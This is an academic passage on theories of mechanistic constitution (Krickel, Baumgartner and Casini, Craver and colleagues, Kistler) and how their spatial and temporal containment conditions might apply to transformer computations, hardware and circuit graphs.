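A temporal part involves the same object as the phenomenon but lasts for only some of the time. A spatial part involves only a portion of that object. In Krickel's example, a mouse swims through the Morris water maze from t₁ to t₄. It turns left at t₂, its hippocampus is active at t₃, and it finds the platform at t₄. The left turn may cause the hippocampal activity, which may cause the mouse to find the platform. These three events occupy different regions of space and time, so the causal relations hold between distinct things. The hippocampal activity is a constituent of the whole swim, which contains it.

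A researcher can apply the theory by comparing similar swims. If mice that enter the pool at a different place show different hippocampal activity, that is evidence for condition (ii). If mice with different hippocampal activity take longer to find the platform, that is evidence for (iii). A normal mouse's stomach meets neither condition, although it too is inside the mouse. Krickel also imagines a mouse whose weak stomach growls whenever it moves quickly, and in that mouse the growling is a constituent because it then affects the mouse's movements.

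The theory has difficulty with a component that becomes active at the moment the phenomenon begins, since no earlier part of the phenomenon can cause its activity. Krickel responds by dividing the first temporal part of the phenomenon into shorter ones until one of them is a cause. This works if the component starts slightly after the phenomenon. If they start together, even the shortest opening part of the phenomenon contains some of the component's activity, so that part and the activity are not wholly distinct. Dividing the component's activity as well would still leave its opening moment without a cause within the phenomenon.

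### Why nobody can intervene on the phenomenon alone

Craver's original theory fails for a different reason. It requires *ideal* interventions, which Woodward defined in 2003. An ideal intervention for testing whether X affects Y must change X, override X's other causes, affect Y only through X, and be independent of anything else that affects Y by another route. For example, someone testing whether a radiator warms a room should turn up the radiator without also closing the window.

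Craver's theory requires an ideal intervention on the phenomenon that changes a constituent. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that none exists if constitution is non-causal. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that touching the plant is an ideal intervention on the folding with respect to the potassium release, and that it changes both.
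2. The folding *supervenes* on its constituents, which means that it cannot change unless at least one of them changes. A cause of the folding therefore always causes a change in some constituent too, which in this case is the release.
3. There are three ways in which the touch could change both. It could change the release by changing the folding, change the folding by changing the release, or change each by a separate route.
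4. The first two ways require causation between the phenomenon and a constituent. If constitution is non-causal, only the separate routes remain.
5. But then the touch affects the release by a route that does not go through the folding, so it is not an ideal intervention.

The same reasoning applies to any other cause of the folding and to any other phenomenon that supervenes on its constituents. For example, nobody can make a duet louder without changing at least one of the voices. An intervention that affects more than one thing by separate routes is called *fat-handed*, like a hand too thick to touch only one thing.

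The argument cannot refute Leuridan, who rejects step 4's assumption that constitution is non-causal. The argument also assumes that the phenomenon and its constituents are not identical. Someone who thinks the folding is the same event as the cells' combined activity would count one effect with two descriptions, rather than two effects.

Woodward later relaxed his definition so that an intervention on a phenomenon may also change whatever the phenomenon supervenes on. This makes Craver's experiments possible again, but it also makes the phenomenon and its constituents count as causes of each other. Baumgartner and Gebharter avoid that result by requiring that, for X to cause Y, some intervention must change X strictly before Y changes. They argue that constituents never meet this condition, because changes in a phenomenon overlap in time with changes in its constituents.

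The condition has this effect only if one treats the folding as a single item. The potassium release comes before the later stages of the folding, so it can cause them if each stage has its own variable. Krickel's theory uses this kind of causation.

Even with the added condition, the experiments do not establish constitution. If every intervention affects both levels by separate routes, those routes are enough to explain why the levels change together, so models with and without constitution predict the same correlations. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore look for evidence in the fact that no intervention separates the two levels.

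### The No De-Coupling theory

Baumgartner and Casini made this inseparability the core of their No De-Coupling theory. An activity is a constituent of a phenomenon if and only if it belongs to some set of activities that meets four conditions:

- **Parthood.** Every joint occurrence of the activities in the set lies within an instance of the phenomenon.
- **Coupling.** Every cause of the phenomenon among the variables under study is also a cause of at least one activity in the set.
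- **Minimality.** Coupling fails for the set that remains if one removes any of the activities.
- **No De-Coupling.** Coupling continues to hold however many further variables one adds to the study.

In the example of the cruising car, the set contains the activities of the engine, axle and wheels. An accident may be a common cause that both stops the car and warps the ashtray. But the accident also damages the engine, so the set remains coupled to the cruise without the ashtray, and minimality excludes the ashtray.

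Nobody can verify No De-Coupling conclusively, because it concerns every variable that anyone might add. Researchers can only keep looking for a cause that changes the phenomenon and leaves the whole set unchanged. If they find one, the set fails, although a particular member might still belong to another set that succeeds. If they repeatedly fail to find one, constitution becomes the best explanation, because a model with only common causes also fits the data but doesn't explain why the search keeps failing.

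Krickel objects that such theories cannot exclude background conditions. A person can complete a word from its first letters only while their heart is beating, but Craver does not count the heartbeat as part of the mechanism for completing words. Whether minimality excludes the heartbeat depends on how one counts indirect causes.

If indirect causes count, stopping the heart also affects the activity of the brain, so the set remains coupled without the heartbeat. But stopping the engine likewise affects the wheels. Any cause that changes the cruise through the engine or the axle also changes the turning of the wheels, so the wheels alone are coupled to the cruise, and minimality excludes the engine. If only direct causes count, the engine stays in the set, but the heartbeat may have to stay too. Parthood could still exclude the heartbeat if the region of the phenomenon included only the brain,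 but the theory would then depend on how one drew that region.

In their 2025 paper, Baumgartner and Casini give a reason besides parthood to regard constitution as non-causal. On typical theories of causation, X causes Y if *there is* something of a certain kind, such as a possible intervention on X that changes Y. According to the No De-Coupling theory, *there is no* cause of the phenomenon that leaves all its constituents unchanged. The claim that X does not cause Y also has this negative form. Constitution is therefore more like causal irrelevance than causation, although constituents, unlike most causally irrelevant things, are closely tied to the phenomenon.

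The form of a definition is weak evidence about the relation it defines. The failure to separate the two levels is better evidence, and Leuridan would have to explain it too. One can usually block the route from a cause to its effect. If nobody can block such a route between a phenomenon and its constituents, that counts against a causal link, whether or not they overlap in space and time.

### What regularity contributes

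Baumgartner and Casini suspect that neither Harbecke's regularity theory nor Krickel's theory yields a distinctly non-causal relation, because both analyse constitution in close analogy to causation. They don't develop the point, but one could argue against Harbecke that the regularity conditions in his first two clauses are the conditions for causation, so only the third clause, which requires inclusion in space and time, distinguishes constituents from causes.

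The charge is correct for the contrast between constituents and outside causes, as the duet and the knock illustrate. Kistler takes a similar view of experiments. He holds that they directly provide only causal information, which researchers combine with facts about location in space and time to arrive at models that include constitution.

But a theory of constitution must also distinguish constituents from irrelevant things in the same region. Inclusion doesn't help with this, because the ashtray is inside the car just as the engine is. The table shows how the two tests work together for the cruise.

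| | Belongs to a minimal condition for the cruise | Belongs to no such condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the cruise** | the running of the engine (constituent) | the rattling of the ashtray (irrelevant part) |
| **Outside the cruise** | filling the tank beforehand (cause) | a radio playing in a house by the road (neither) |

De Souter describes a proof by Baumgartner and Falk that shows precisely why minimality excludes the ashtray. A factor belongs in a minimal condition only if there are two cases, one where the factor and the outcome are both present and one where both are absent. In both cases, the condition's other factors must be present and every alternative condition must be absent. Anna's singing passes this test for the duet. Ben may sing his part on two evenings, but the duet takes place only when Anna sings too. No such pair of cases exists for the rattling of the ashtray.

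The test works only if the cases vary enough. If the air conditioning ran exactly when the engine did, comparing cases could not show which of the two the cruise depended on. Someone would have to drive with the air conditioning off to find out.

The push on the first domino is inside the fall of the row and makes a difference to it, so by these two tests it is a constituent of the fall. The table has no separate category for it. If premise 2 is true, the push causes only the rest of the fall. If we instead count the fall as beginning just after the push, the push is outside the fall and can be a cause of the whole fall.

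## Where a phenomenon begins and ends

Whether the push on the first domino is inside the fall of the row depends on when the fall starts. We can't use the containment clause to decide when it starts, because the clause compares two regions, and we have to specify the phenomenon's region before we can apply it.

Philosophers have set the boundaries of a phenomenon in two ways. One is to treat the phenomenon as the activity of an object, such as a bicycle moving or a rat swimming through a maze. The phenomenon then occupies the same space as the object for as long as the activity lasts. The other is to treat it as a process that leads from an input to an output, which includes everything on the causal route between them.

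The two can conflict. Suppose Clara hears the question "What is 37 times 46?" and works out the answer with pencil and paper. She writes down 222 and 1480, reads them off the paper, adds them, and says "1702".

| Event | Phenomenon as Clara's activity | Phenomenon as the process from question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve cells in her brain fire as she adds | inside | inside |
| The figures 222 and 1480 appear on the paper | outside, because the paper is not part of Clara | inside, because the question led to them and they lead to the answer |
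| Her stomach digests her lunch | inside | outside |
| A teacher chooses the two numbers the day before | outside | outside |

Philosophers disagree about whether cases like the figures on the paper are examples of "extended cognition", the view that some of a person's thinking takes place outside the body. Baumgartner and Casini list several writers who have used the input-output view in that debate. One of them, Smart (2022), argues that when a person uses a wearable holographic device to predict the structure of a protein, the device and its holograms are constituents of the predicting.

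### The activity of an object

Kaiser and Krickel require an account of phenomena to fit what biologists actually study, distinguish constitutive from causal explanation, and make phenomena the sort of thing a mechanism can constitute. They think the last requirement rules out anything without spatial and temporal parts. They propose that phenomena are "object-involving occurrents", which meet this requirement because the object has a location and its activity has a duration. They therefore extend Craver's parthood condition to time as well as space, but add that the spatial part of the condition does not always hold.

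The proposal also suggests where a phenomenon begins. Kaiser and Krickel observe that an input usually triggers a mechanism, as a nerve signal triggers the contraction of a muscle, and that an explanation may mention both. They say the signal causes the contraction, while the mechanism constitutes it. For the dominoes, the object is the row, its activity is falling, and the push of a finger is a trigger that comes before the falling.

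On this view, a constitutive explanation of cell division addresses the dividing, which stops when there are two cells. It doesn't address the resulting state of there being two cells, because that state has no built-in ending. If the state were the last stage of the mechanism, the mechanism would continue for as long as the two cells existed. If it came after the mechanism, it would be an ordinary effect.

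Kaiser and Krickel also rejected two versions of the input-output view. In the first, the phenomenon consists of only the input event and the output event. The mechanism occurs between them, so it is not inside the phenomenon. In the second, the phenomenon is whatever has the right inputs and outputs, which leaves open what happens in between. When a stimulated nerve cell activates its neighbour, neuroscientists also want to explain the pattern of current that travels along the cell's fibre, but the same input could in principle lead to the same output without that pattern.

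Their own view works best for things with a clear outline, such as cells and rats. They acknowledge that immune systems and ecosystems have less clear boundaries. Even a clear outline can enclose things that aren't constituents, as Clara's body encloses her digestion, so some further condition must determine which of the things inside are constituents.

### A process from an input to an output

The opposite worry is that there may be no object to draw an outline around. For this reason, Craver, Glennan and Povich give up objects as the bearers of phenomena in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. When one nerve cell passes a signal to another, the mechanism spans two cells. When a riverbank erodes, or when air scatters sunlight and makes the sky blue, no single thing performs the activity.

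A revision of Craver's theory treats a phenomenon ψ as a process that begins with an input, ψin, and ends with an output, ψout. Its main example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. The touch is the input and the backward movement is the output. In between, touch-sensitive neurons fire, other neurons pass the signal on to motor neurons, and muscles contract. The route from input to output may branch, rejoin and include backup pathways.

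They place the input and the output outside the process, as its boundaries. This answers the objection that the mechanism falls into a gap in the phenomenon, because the phenomenon is now the process between input and output. For the dominoes, this gives the same result as Kaiser and Krickel's view if we choose the push as the input. If we choose the decision to push instead, the push is inside the process. Kistler says that people make this choice according to their practical or explanatory interests, and a researcher who studies a transformer has to make it too.

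Once the two ends are in place, the thesis of Craver and colleagues is that "constitutive relevance is causal betweenness": a constituent is an event that lies causally between the input and the output. They trace the idea to Hans Reichenbach, who in 1956 defined betweenness by probabilities. Roughly, B lies between A and C if

P(C | B) > P(C | A) and P(C | A and B) = P(C | B).

The first part requires B to make C more likely than A does. The second requires that, once we know B has happened, learning about A doesn't change the probability of C. Wesley Salmon objected in 1980 that an intermediate event can make the outcome less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a footballer's shot has a 40 per cent chance of going in, but it hits the referee's head, and only 5 per cent of such deflections end in a goal. If this one does, the deflection lies between the shot and the goal even though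 it cut the chance of a goal from 40 to 5 per cent. Craver and colleagues therefore require a continuous process in which the input helps to produce the constituent and the constituent helps to produce the output. They leave open what production is, but note that it must somehow cover mechanisms that work by inhibiting or disconnecting something.

The old condition that a component be part of the system S no longer excludes anything, because if S is merely a name for all the things involved in the process, each of them is trivially part of S. Kaiser and Krickel start with the region and use it to limit what can be a constituent, whereas Craver and colleagues start with the causal route and take the phenomenon's region to be whatever the events on that route fill. On the latter view, both halves of Harbecke's clause (iii) would hold automatically for any complete list of constituents, so neither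 could exclude anything.

### The experiments that reveal a constituent

Craver and colleagues pair this thesis with a criterion for research, which they call "matched interlevel experiments". To establish that an activity φ of some component is a constituent of ψ, it is enough that four conditions hold:

1. When an experimenter brings about ψin while preventing or inhibiting φ, ψout changes or fails to occur. For example, touching the worm's head while a touch neuron is out of action does not make the worm back up.
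2. When an experimenter stimulates φ directly, ψout occurs. An electric current in the neuron makes the worm back up without any touch.
3. When an experimenter brings about ψin and ψout follows, φ occurs too. The neuron fires when the touched worm backs up.
4. The activity in the experiments under 1 and 2 is of the same kind as the activity under 3, and its intensity falls in an overlapping range.

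The fourth condition, *matching*, rules out treating two different activities as one. Suppose a touch makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, and an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron with a steady 80 pulses a second. Both count as "activating" the neuron, but these two findings do not show that the bursts make the worm turn. Intensity matters for a similar reason. Brushing the worm's head with a hair raises a neuron's firing rate, and an extremely high firing rate can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm with a hair cannot kill its neurons.

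Each of these experiments intervenes at one stage and measures another, and the stages don't overlap. None intervenes on the whole process to change one of its parts, so the fat-handedness argument against Craver's original theory doesn't apply. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the experiments no longer intervene on the phenomenon either. If the phenomenon is the relation between touch and retreat, then touching the worm changes only the input. Changing the relation would require something like rewiring the worm's nervous system.

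The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, and Craver and colleagues give two examples of constituents that it misses. In one, either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma on its own. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates and the concentration stays the same, so the first condition fails for the removed kidney even though it was doing half the regulating.

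The other example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle between the two pedal cranks. The input is pushing on the pedals, and the output is forward motion. Removing the bracket stops the bicycle, so the first condition holds. But stimulating the bracket cannot drive the bicycle along a flat road, and pedalling does not alter the bracket, which is meant to stay as it is. Craver and colleagues think that every mechanism has such *standing conditions*, stable structures that make the activity possible, and they count the bracket as a constituent.

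Since the criterion is sufficient but not necessary, something can fail it and still be a constituent. Craver had used his older theory to exclude things such as the increased blood flow during a cognitive task, which the new criterion cannot do. Baumgartner and Casini point out that this favours those who believe in extended cognition. Under the criterion, experiments could establish that Clara's figures on the paper are constituents of her calculation, but not rule it out.

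### Three readings of "between"

Baumgartner and Casini's main objection is that "causally between" is ambiguous and that none of its possible meanings fits both the criterion and the examples.

On the *path* reading, φ lies between the input and the output if the input can affect φ and φ can affect the output. The criterion is sufficient for this, so it is only a mild objection that some of its requirements are unnecessary. The third condition establishes that the input affects φ, and either the first or the second establishes that φ affects the output, so one of those two is unnecessary. Matching is also unnecessary, because a path exists even if the values of φ that the input can produce are not the values that affect the output. Baumgartner and Casini take these extra requirements mainly as a sign that Craver and colleagues meant something stronger.

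The stronger meaning, the *process* reading, requires that influence can pass all the way through φ on a single occasion. Baumgartner and Casini illustrate the difference with finasteride, a drug that lowers testosterone. Suppose that hair grows only if testosterone falls below some threshold and that the drug never lowers it that far. Then the drug affects testosterone and testosterone affects hair growth, but the drug doesn't affect hair growth. Their counterexample shows that matching, which seems designed to exclude such cases, doesn't exclude all of them.

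The counterexample is abstract, so imagine a doorbell that works as it describes. Pressing the button (I) always makes a wire live (W). There is also a relay, a switch that can be closed (R) or open, and a dial with three positions, D₁, D₂ and D₃, that stands for the background conditions. Whether the bell rings (B) depends on all of these. In the notation of the hot-lunch example:

W ↔ I

R ↔ D₁ + D₃\*I

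B ↔ D₁\*W\*R + D₂\*R + D₃\*W

| Dial | When the relay is closed | When the bell rings | Experiment that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | if the wire is live and the relay is closed | Press the button and hold the relay open: the bell stays silent |
| 2 | only if someone closes it by hand | if the relay is closed | Close the relay by hand: the bell rings |
| 3 | if someone presses the button | if the wire is live | Press the button: the relay closes and the bell rings |

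An experimenter who happens to run each experiment at the dial position shown will find all the conditions satisfied, including matching, since "closed" means the same thing throughout. The relay therefore meets the criterion for being a constituent of the process from button to bell. But pressing the button never rings the bell by way of the relay, because at positions 1 and 2 the relay doesn't respond to the button, and at position 3 the bell doesn't respond to the relay. So on the process reading, the criterion is not even sufficient.

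Baumgartner and Casini instead recommend an established test, in which one presses the button while leaving the dial alone and holding the wire in the state it would have been in without the press. The press doesn't change the bell's behaviour at any dial position, so no influence passes through the relay. If one holds the relay open rather than fixing the wire, a press still rings the bell at position 3, so influence passes through the wire.

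A defender could repair the criterion simply by restoring a clause from Craver's 2007 theory, which required its experiments to take place "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", and taking it to mean one fixed set of conditions for all the experiments. The doorbell would then no longer be a counterexample, because at least one experiment fails at each position. At position 1, closing the relay by hand has no effect, since it is already closed and the wire is dead. At position 2, pressing the button doesn't ring the bell. At position 3, the bell rings even if someone holds the relay open.

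The process reading can also handle the kidneys, by preventing one kidney from compensating and then checking whether the other makes a difference. The bracket is harder, because pedalling has no effect on it, so it isn't on any path from pedalling to motion. To include it, Baumgartner and Casini consider a *modulation* reading, on which φ counts as between if it lies on the path or alters how the path works. For example, oxygen modulates the path from a burning match to a forest fire. The match causes the fire only if there is oxygen, but it doesn't cause the oxygen.

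Baumgartner and Casini call this reading incoherent, because something that the input doesn't affect is not causally between the input and anything else. Craver and colleagues had argued that the bracket counts as causally between the pedalling and the motion because it is part of an event that occurs between them, the turning of the spindle in the bracket. Baumgartner and Casini reply that this places the bracket between the two in space and time, but not causally.

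### Gravity, oxygen and the bracket

A weaker version of the thesis would say that a constituent is either causally between the input and the output or a standing condition of the process that links them. This would make gravity, a moderate temperature and the oxygen in the air constituents of cycling, and of almost everything else that happens on Earth. Including only the standing conditions that hold during the process wouldn't help, because gravity, wind and the friction of the road all act between the pedalling and the motion.

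Restricting constituents to parts of the bicycle would include the bracket and exclude the wind. But it would bring back the acting object, which Craver and colleagues had removed because they blamed it for the original theory's problems. According to Baumgartner and Casini, a defender has to accept either far too many constituents or the object and its parts.

Reintroducing the object may not be enough to exclude gravity. In the thin sense of "part", the Earth's pull on the frame counts as part of the bicycle because it acts inside the bicycle's region. To exclude it, we must also require that whatever is acting be part of the bicycle, as Craver's 2007 condition did. This requirement rules out the Earth but still admits the bracket.

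A defender of betweenness might try to identify constituents without appealing to the bicycle. Craver and colleagues suggest that there may be "more than one way to lie causally between" an input and an output, and they understand events as entities engaging in activities. The defender could therefore count an entity as a constituent if it *participates* in an event on the route. The bracket participates in the spindle's turning because the spindle turns against it. The road also participates in the wheel's rolling, which the defender can accept because nothing in the input-output view confines cycling to the bicycle. But the Earth participates too, because its pull presses the tyres to the road. The defender can reply that explanations leave out what nearly all mechanisms share because nobody needs to be told about it. That is reasonable as a point about explanations, but it gives up Craver's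 original aim of describing all and only the relevant components.

The theories therefore disagree about whether a standing condition is a constituent, even when everyone agrees that it lies inside the phenomenon's region. Kaiser and Krickel allow states as well as changes to be components, such as the open state of an ion channel, so the bracket's being in place could qualify. Harbecke's conditions also seem to include it, since an intact bracket is part of a minimally sufficient condition for the ride and is located where the ride is. Whether they also include gravity depends on which cases one compares. If all the rides take place on Earth, the other factors guarantee motion by themselves, so minimality excludes gravity. If the comparison includes someone pedalling in a space station, gravity makes a difference and is included.

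Baumgartner and Casini's No De-Coupling theory implies the opposite about the bracket, although it counts both kidneys as constituents. They argue that the bracket and the movement are independent and so share no causes. This can't be right as it stands, because they also hold that the bracket influences the movement, and a hammer blow can cause both the bracket to shatter and the bicycle to stop. They could reach the same conclusion through minimality, at least if indirect causes count, because the blow also stops the spindle.

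### Does anything remain besides causation?

If a constituent is simply an event on the causal route, it may not need a separate name. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that the revision makes constitutive explanation a kind of causal explanation, and they count this against it. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, draws a similar conclusion but doesn't regard it as a loss for the study of mechanisms. She agrees that the revision frees Craver's theory from incoherence, but argues that it does so by replacing parts and wholes with a sequence of causes. From classic experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, she finds that experiments satisfying the criterion establish *causal mediation*, in which one thing affects another through a third. Their results can be explained without a further relation of constitution. She argues that the defences she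 considers, including appeals to levels and to a special explanatory value of constitution, all fail once constitution is identified with betweenness. She attributes the power of mechanistic research to its methods for investigating causes at many scales.

The conclusion depends on that identification. In *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments* (2020), she and Holm argued that an account based on the failure to separate phenomena from their constituents describes memory experiments better. Someone who still finds that account convincing could accept the 2026 argument and take it as a reason to reject betweenness.

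A defender of betweenness can answer that two relations are involved, one causal and the other between part and whole. A railway station belongs to a line because track connects it to both termini, but the track doesn't connect it to the line itself. Similarly, the firing of the worm's neuron is causally related to the touch and the retreat, but it is part of the whole process. Craver and colleagues insist that a constituent is part of the process, so it neither causes the process nor results from it.

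This preserves the distinction between causing a process and belonging to it. It doesn't provide separate evidence of constitution, because anyone who knows all the causal facts and has chosen where the process begins and ends can work out which events are constituents. Şerban seems to be right about that. Whether the result counts as eliminating constitution or explaining it depends partly on how independent one expects the relation to be.

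Kistler thinks the damage goes further. Each event in the chain between touch and retreat is a process with an input and an output, so a chain of smaller events can replace it. The firing of a neuron becomes a series of movements of channels and ions, and each movement can be broken down further. If this continues, the worm's retreat becomes a single chain of elementary events, and "neuron" and "worm" merely label stretches of it. Kistler calls this "mechanistic nihilism". It presupposes that there is a lowest level, which may be false, and that causation applies there, which some philosophers of physics doubt. It also fits badly with laboratory practice. Researchers touch a worm with an instrument about as big as its head, measure a neuron with an electrode fine enough for one cell, and watch the whole worm through a magnifying glass. They manipulate and observe things at several levels,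 and Kistler takes this as a strong reason to regard all of them as real.

A defender could reply that the labels pick out something real. A stretch of road between two towns exists whether or not a map names it, and the same could be true of the stretch of a causal chain that makes up a neuron's firing. Craver and colleagues say that their theory keeps levels, since the whole process is on a higher level than its constituents. But this defence doesn't tell a researcher which stretches are worth marking off, and Kistler objects that, in their theory, no experiment bears on that question.

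His own solution, which is meant to yield models with several levels, keeps the experiments and restores the inclusion requirement. A candidate is a constituent if the input affects it, it affects the output, it lies inside the organism S, and it is active after the input and before the output. By this test, the figures on Clara's paper are not constituents of her calculation.

Kistler also wants to count stable conditions such as the bracket as constituents, and says the same experiments can identify them. But his criterion requires the input to affect each constituent, and pedalling doesn't affect the bracket. He would have to drop that requirement for standing conditions and rely on the effects of removing them. The spatial condition would then have to exclude the wind and the road, which requires an organism or a machine with an outline. Kistler leaves open how his approach would apply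 to an epidemic, whose parts may be far apart in space and time.

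## What place and time mean inside a transformer

Kistler's criterion requires an organism or a machine with a spatial boundary. A computer has one, and when a language model continues "A B … A" with "B", particular chips do the calculation over a certain period of time. The simplest way to apply the containment clause to a transformer is therefore to say that each activity occupies the hardware that carries it out, for as long as the activity lasts. This is the activity's *hardware region*. One can also locate an activity by its layer and token position, regardless of which chip carries it out. For example, the previous-token head marks B at layer 1, position 2. This layer and position give the activity's *graph location*, its place in the graph of the model's calculations.

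### Chips and clock time

Hardware regions would work well if each part of a transformer had its own piece of hardware. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, calls a system "enbrained" to the degree that dedicated hardware carries out the major parts of its algorithm. Brains are fairly enbrained, since the visual cortex handles vision year after year. Current language models are not, because the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) may work on one layer, then the next, then another user's prompt in rapid succession. Data also move in memory, and different parts of one reply may come from different processors.

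Suppose Anna asks a model for a rhyme while Ben asks it for a recipe, and the server processes the two prompts together in one *batch* for efficiency. If Anna's computation occupies the whole GPU while it runs, Ben's computation lies inside hers, although it is not part of hers. The rat's cage raised a similar problem, and the solution was to count only the exact region that an activity occupies. Here that region would be the circuits working on Anna's prompt, only while they are working on it. This excludes Ben's recipe, but identifying the region requires already knowing which calculations belong to Anna's prompt.

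In the mathematics of the transformer, Ben's prompt has no effect on Anna's rhyme. On a GPU it can have one, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GPU may split a long sum between processors when the batch is small and leave it whole when the batch is large. By enlarging the batch, Ben's prompt can therefore change the last digits of Anna's numbers. If two words are almost equally probable, that can change which one the model picks, and with it the words that follow.

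This influence comes from how the server runs the model. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) points out that a different batch can change the bits of the output while the mathematical computation stays the same. Zhao and colleagues remove the influence by processing each prompt alone and then padding the batch to a constant size while the model generates its replies.

Hardware regions may also be in several pieces. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of spreading a model over GPUs, including *pipeline parallelism*, which puts different layers on different GPUs, and *tensor parallelism*, which splits the matrices of a single layer. With two GPUs, a product XW can become X₁W₁ + X₂W₂, and neither GPU has the result until they add the two terms. Harbecke could accept this, since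 he allows regions to be scattered in any way. But the region changes whenever the operator uses a different number of GPUs, while the layer computes the same function apart from rounding differences, which can affect accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues split the layers of Qwen3-8B over one, two, four or eight GPUs, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by more than 4 per cent.

Clock time is unstable too. Suppose a 12-layer model processes a nine-token text, with each layer taking one step. If the server has the whole text from the start, it can process all the positions at once, layer by layer, so it computes layer 1 at position 9 in step 1 and layer 12 at position 5 in step 12. If the tokens arrive one at a time, each position goes through all 12 layers before the next one starts, so the server computes layer 12 at position 5 in step 60 and layer 1 at position 9 in step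 97. The order reverses, although the model computes the same function of the same tokens. Zhao and colleagues explain that ordinary servers use both methods, processing the prompt in parallel and then generating the reply one token at a time.

### The order of influence

The order can reverse because neither calculation depends on the other. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) states the underlying rule: the vector at one position after a layer depends only on vectors at the same or earlier positions after the layer before. Let (ℓ, i) stand for the vector at position i after layer ℓ. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

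(ℓ, i) can influence (m, j) if and only if ℓ < m and i ≤ j.

"Can" means that the model's connections allow it, although on a given text the heads may attend elsewhere. In the example, (1, 9) cannot influence (12, 5) because position 9 comes after position 5, and (12, 5) cannot influence (1, 9) because layer 12 comes after layer 1. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a *partial order*, since it leaves some pairs unordered. The server may compute such pairs in either order. Similarly, in special relativity, observers may disagree about which of two events came first if the events are too far apart for light to travel from one to the other.

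The order of the layers limits what a model can do. A model asked which country a novel's author was born in may identify the author only in a late layer, when too few layers remain to find the country. Earlier layers could have used the author's identity, but they cannot receive it. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Biran and colleagues that feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66 per cent of such failures.

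The order also depends on the model's design. *Turbo Connection* (2026) adds links from higher layers at one position to lower layers at the next. These links create no loop because they always lead to a later token. With a link from layer 12 to layer 1, layer 12 at position 5 could influence layer 1 at position 9 through the positions in between. A server could then no longer compute layer 1 at position 9 before layer 12 at position 5.

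### One graph inside another

A layer is too coarse a unit for most questions about mechanisms, because it contains attention heads and usually also an *MLP*, a block of artificial neurons that works on each position separately after the heads have run. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a graph with a separate node for each component at each token position. An edge leads from one node to another if the first node's output enters the second node's calculation. A *circuit* is a subgraph, meaning a set of nodes and edges that includes both ends of every edge in it.

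Haklay and colleagues treat each position separately because the same connection can help at one position and do harm at another. They ranked the connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model, by importance for one task. Letting effects at different positions cancel out replaced 17.1 per cent of the connections in the top 1 per cent. Rankings by the same method on different samples of the data differed by only 3.9 per cent.

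One can combine Harbecke's account of parts and wholes with the computation graphs of Haklay and colleagues, though neither work discusses the other's topic. An activity φ then lies within a phenomenon ψ if every node and edge of φ's subgraph also belongs to ψ's subgraph. Ben's recipe is outside Anna's computation because the two share no nodes. A layer's location doesn't depend on how many GPUs share the work or on clock order.

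This relation obeys the three rules of ground mereology, so it can serve in the containment clause. However, it allows the same parts to have more than one fusion, which general extensional mereology rules out. If we leave out the steps between the previous-token head at B's position and the induction head at the final position, a single edge connects the two heads. The two nodes without the edge form one subgraph, and the two nodes with the edge form another. Both subgraphs contain the two heads, and every part of each overlaps at least one head, because an edge without its end nodes is not a subgraph. Both are therefore fusions of the same two heads.

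The problem resembles Kistler's point about atoms and the bond between them. It matters for Harbecke's coverage clause, which requires the phenomenon to be part of the fusion of its constituents. If the fusion includes only the two heads, a phenomenon that includes the connection between them extends beyond the fusion and fails the clause.

One could count edges as parts and list the connection as another constituent. Alternatively, one could define a region by its nodes alone and include every edge between them, so that each set of nodes has exactly one fusion. But two circuits with the same heads and different connections would then occupy the same region, and Haklay and colleagues select individual edges to tell such circuits apart.

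### Weights

The nodes stand for *activations*, the values that the model computes during a pass. The *weights*, the numbers that the model learned in training, don't fit into the graph in the same way, because a head's weight matrices belong to one layer but the model uses them at every position and in every pass.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) supposes that a transformer has a separate set of weights for each position. The prediction at position 5 then depends only on the first five tokens and the first five sets of weights. Each use of the weights now has a location, so we can ask what would happen if the weights changed at position 2 alone. A real model uses the same set of weights at every position, so changing a weight affects every position.

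Another possibility is not to treat weights as nodes at all. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a function that calculates its value from those of other variables. In its description of a small neural network, the activations are the variables and the weights appear in the functions. A weight is then part of the rule for how one node depends on others, so it is neither upstream nor downstream of them.

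The weights resemble the bicycle's bottom bracket in that the input does not change them during the pass, but the activity would fail without them. They can still be given a place if we treat them as Harbecke treats receptors, where only the activation is a candidate constituent. Applying a weight matrix at layer 1, position 2 is an activity with a graph location, although the matrix itself has no position. The training that produced the matrix lies outside every pass and is an ordinary earlier cause.

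### What a head leaves behind

A head runs in one layer, but its output stays in the residual stream for later layers to read. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) writes each layer's output as the sum of its input and what its heads and MLP add. That input is the previous layer's output, so one can expand it the same way, back to the start. In the resulting "unrolled" graph, a head in layer 1 has a direct edge to each later component that reads the stream.

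The choice of graph can determine whether the head's output is inside a phenomenon. Suppose the phenomenon covers only layers 5 to 8. In a graph with a node for the residual stream after each layer, the output of the layer-1 head passes through the nodes after layers 5, 6 and 7, so it is inside. In the unrolled graph, the head's node is outside, and an edge runs directly from it to a component in layer 8.

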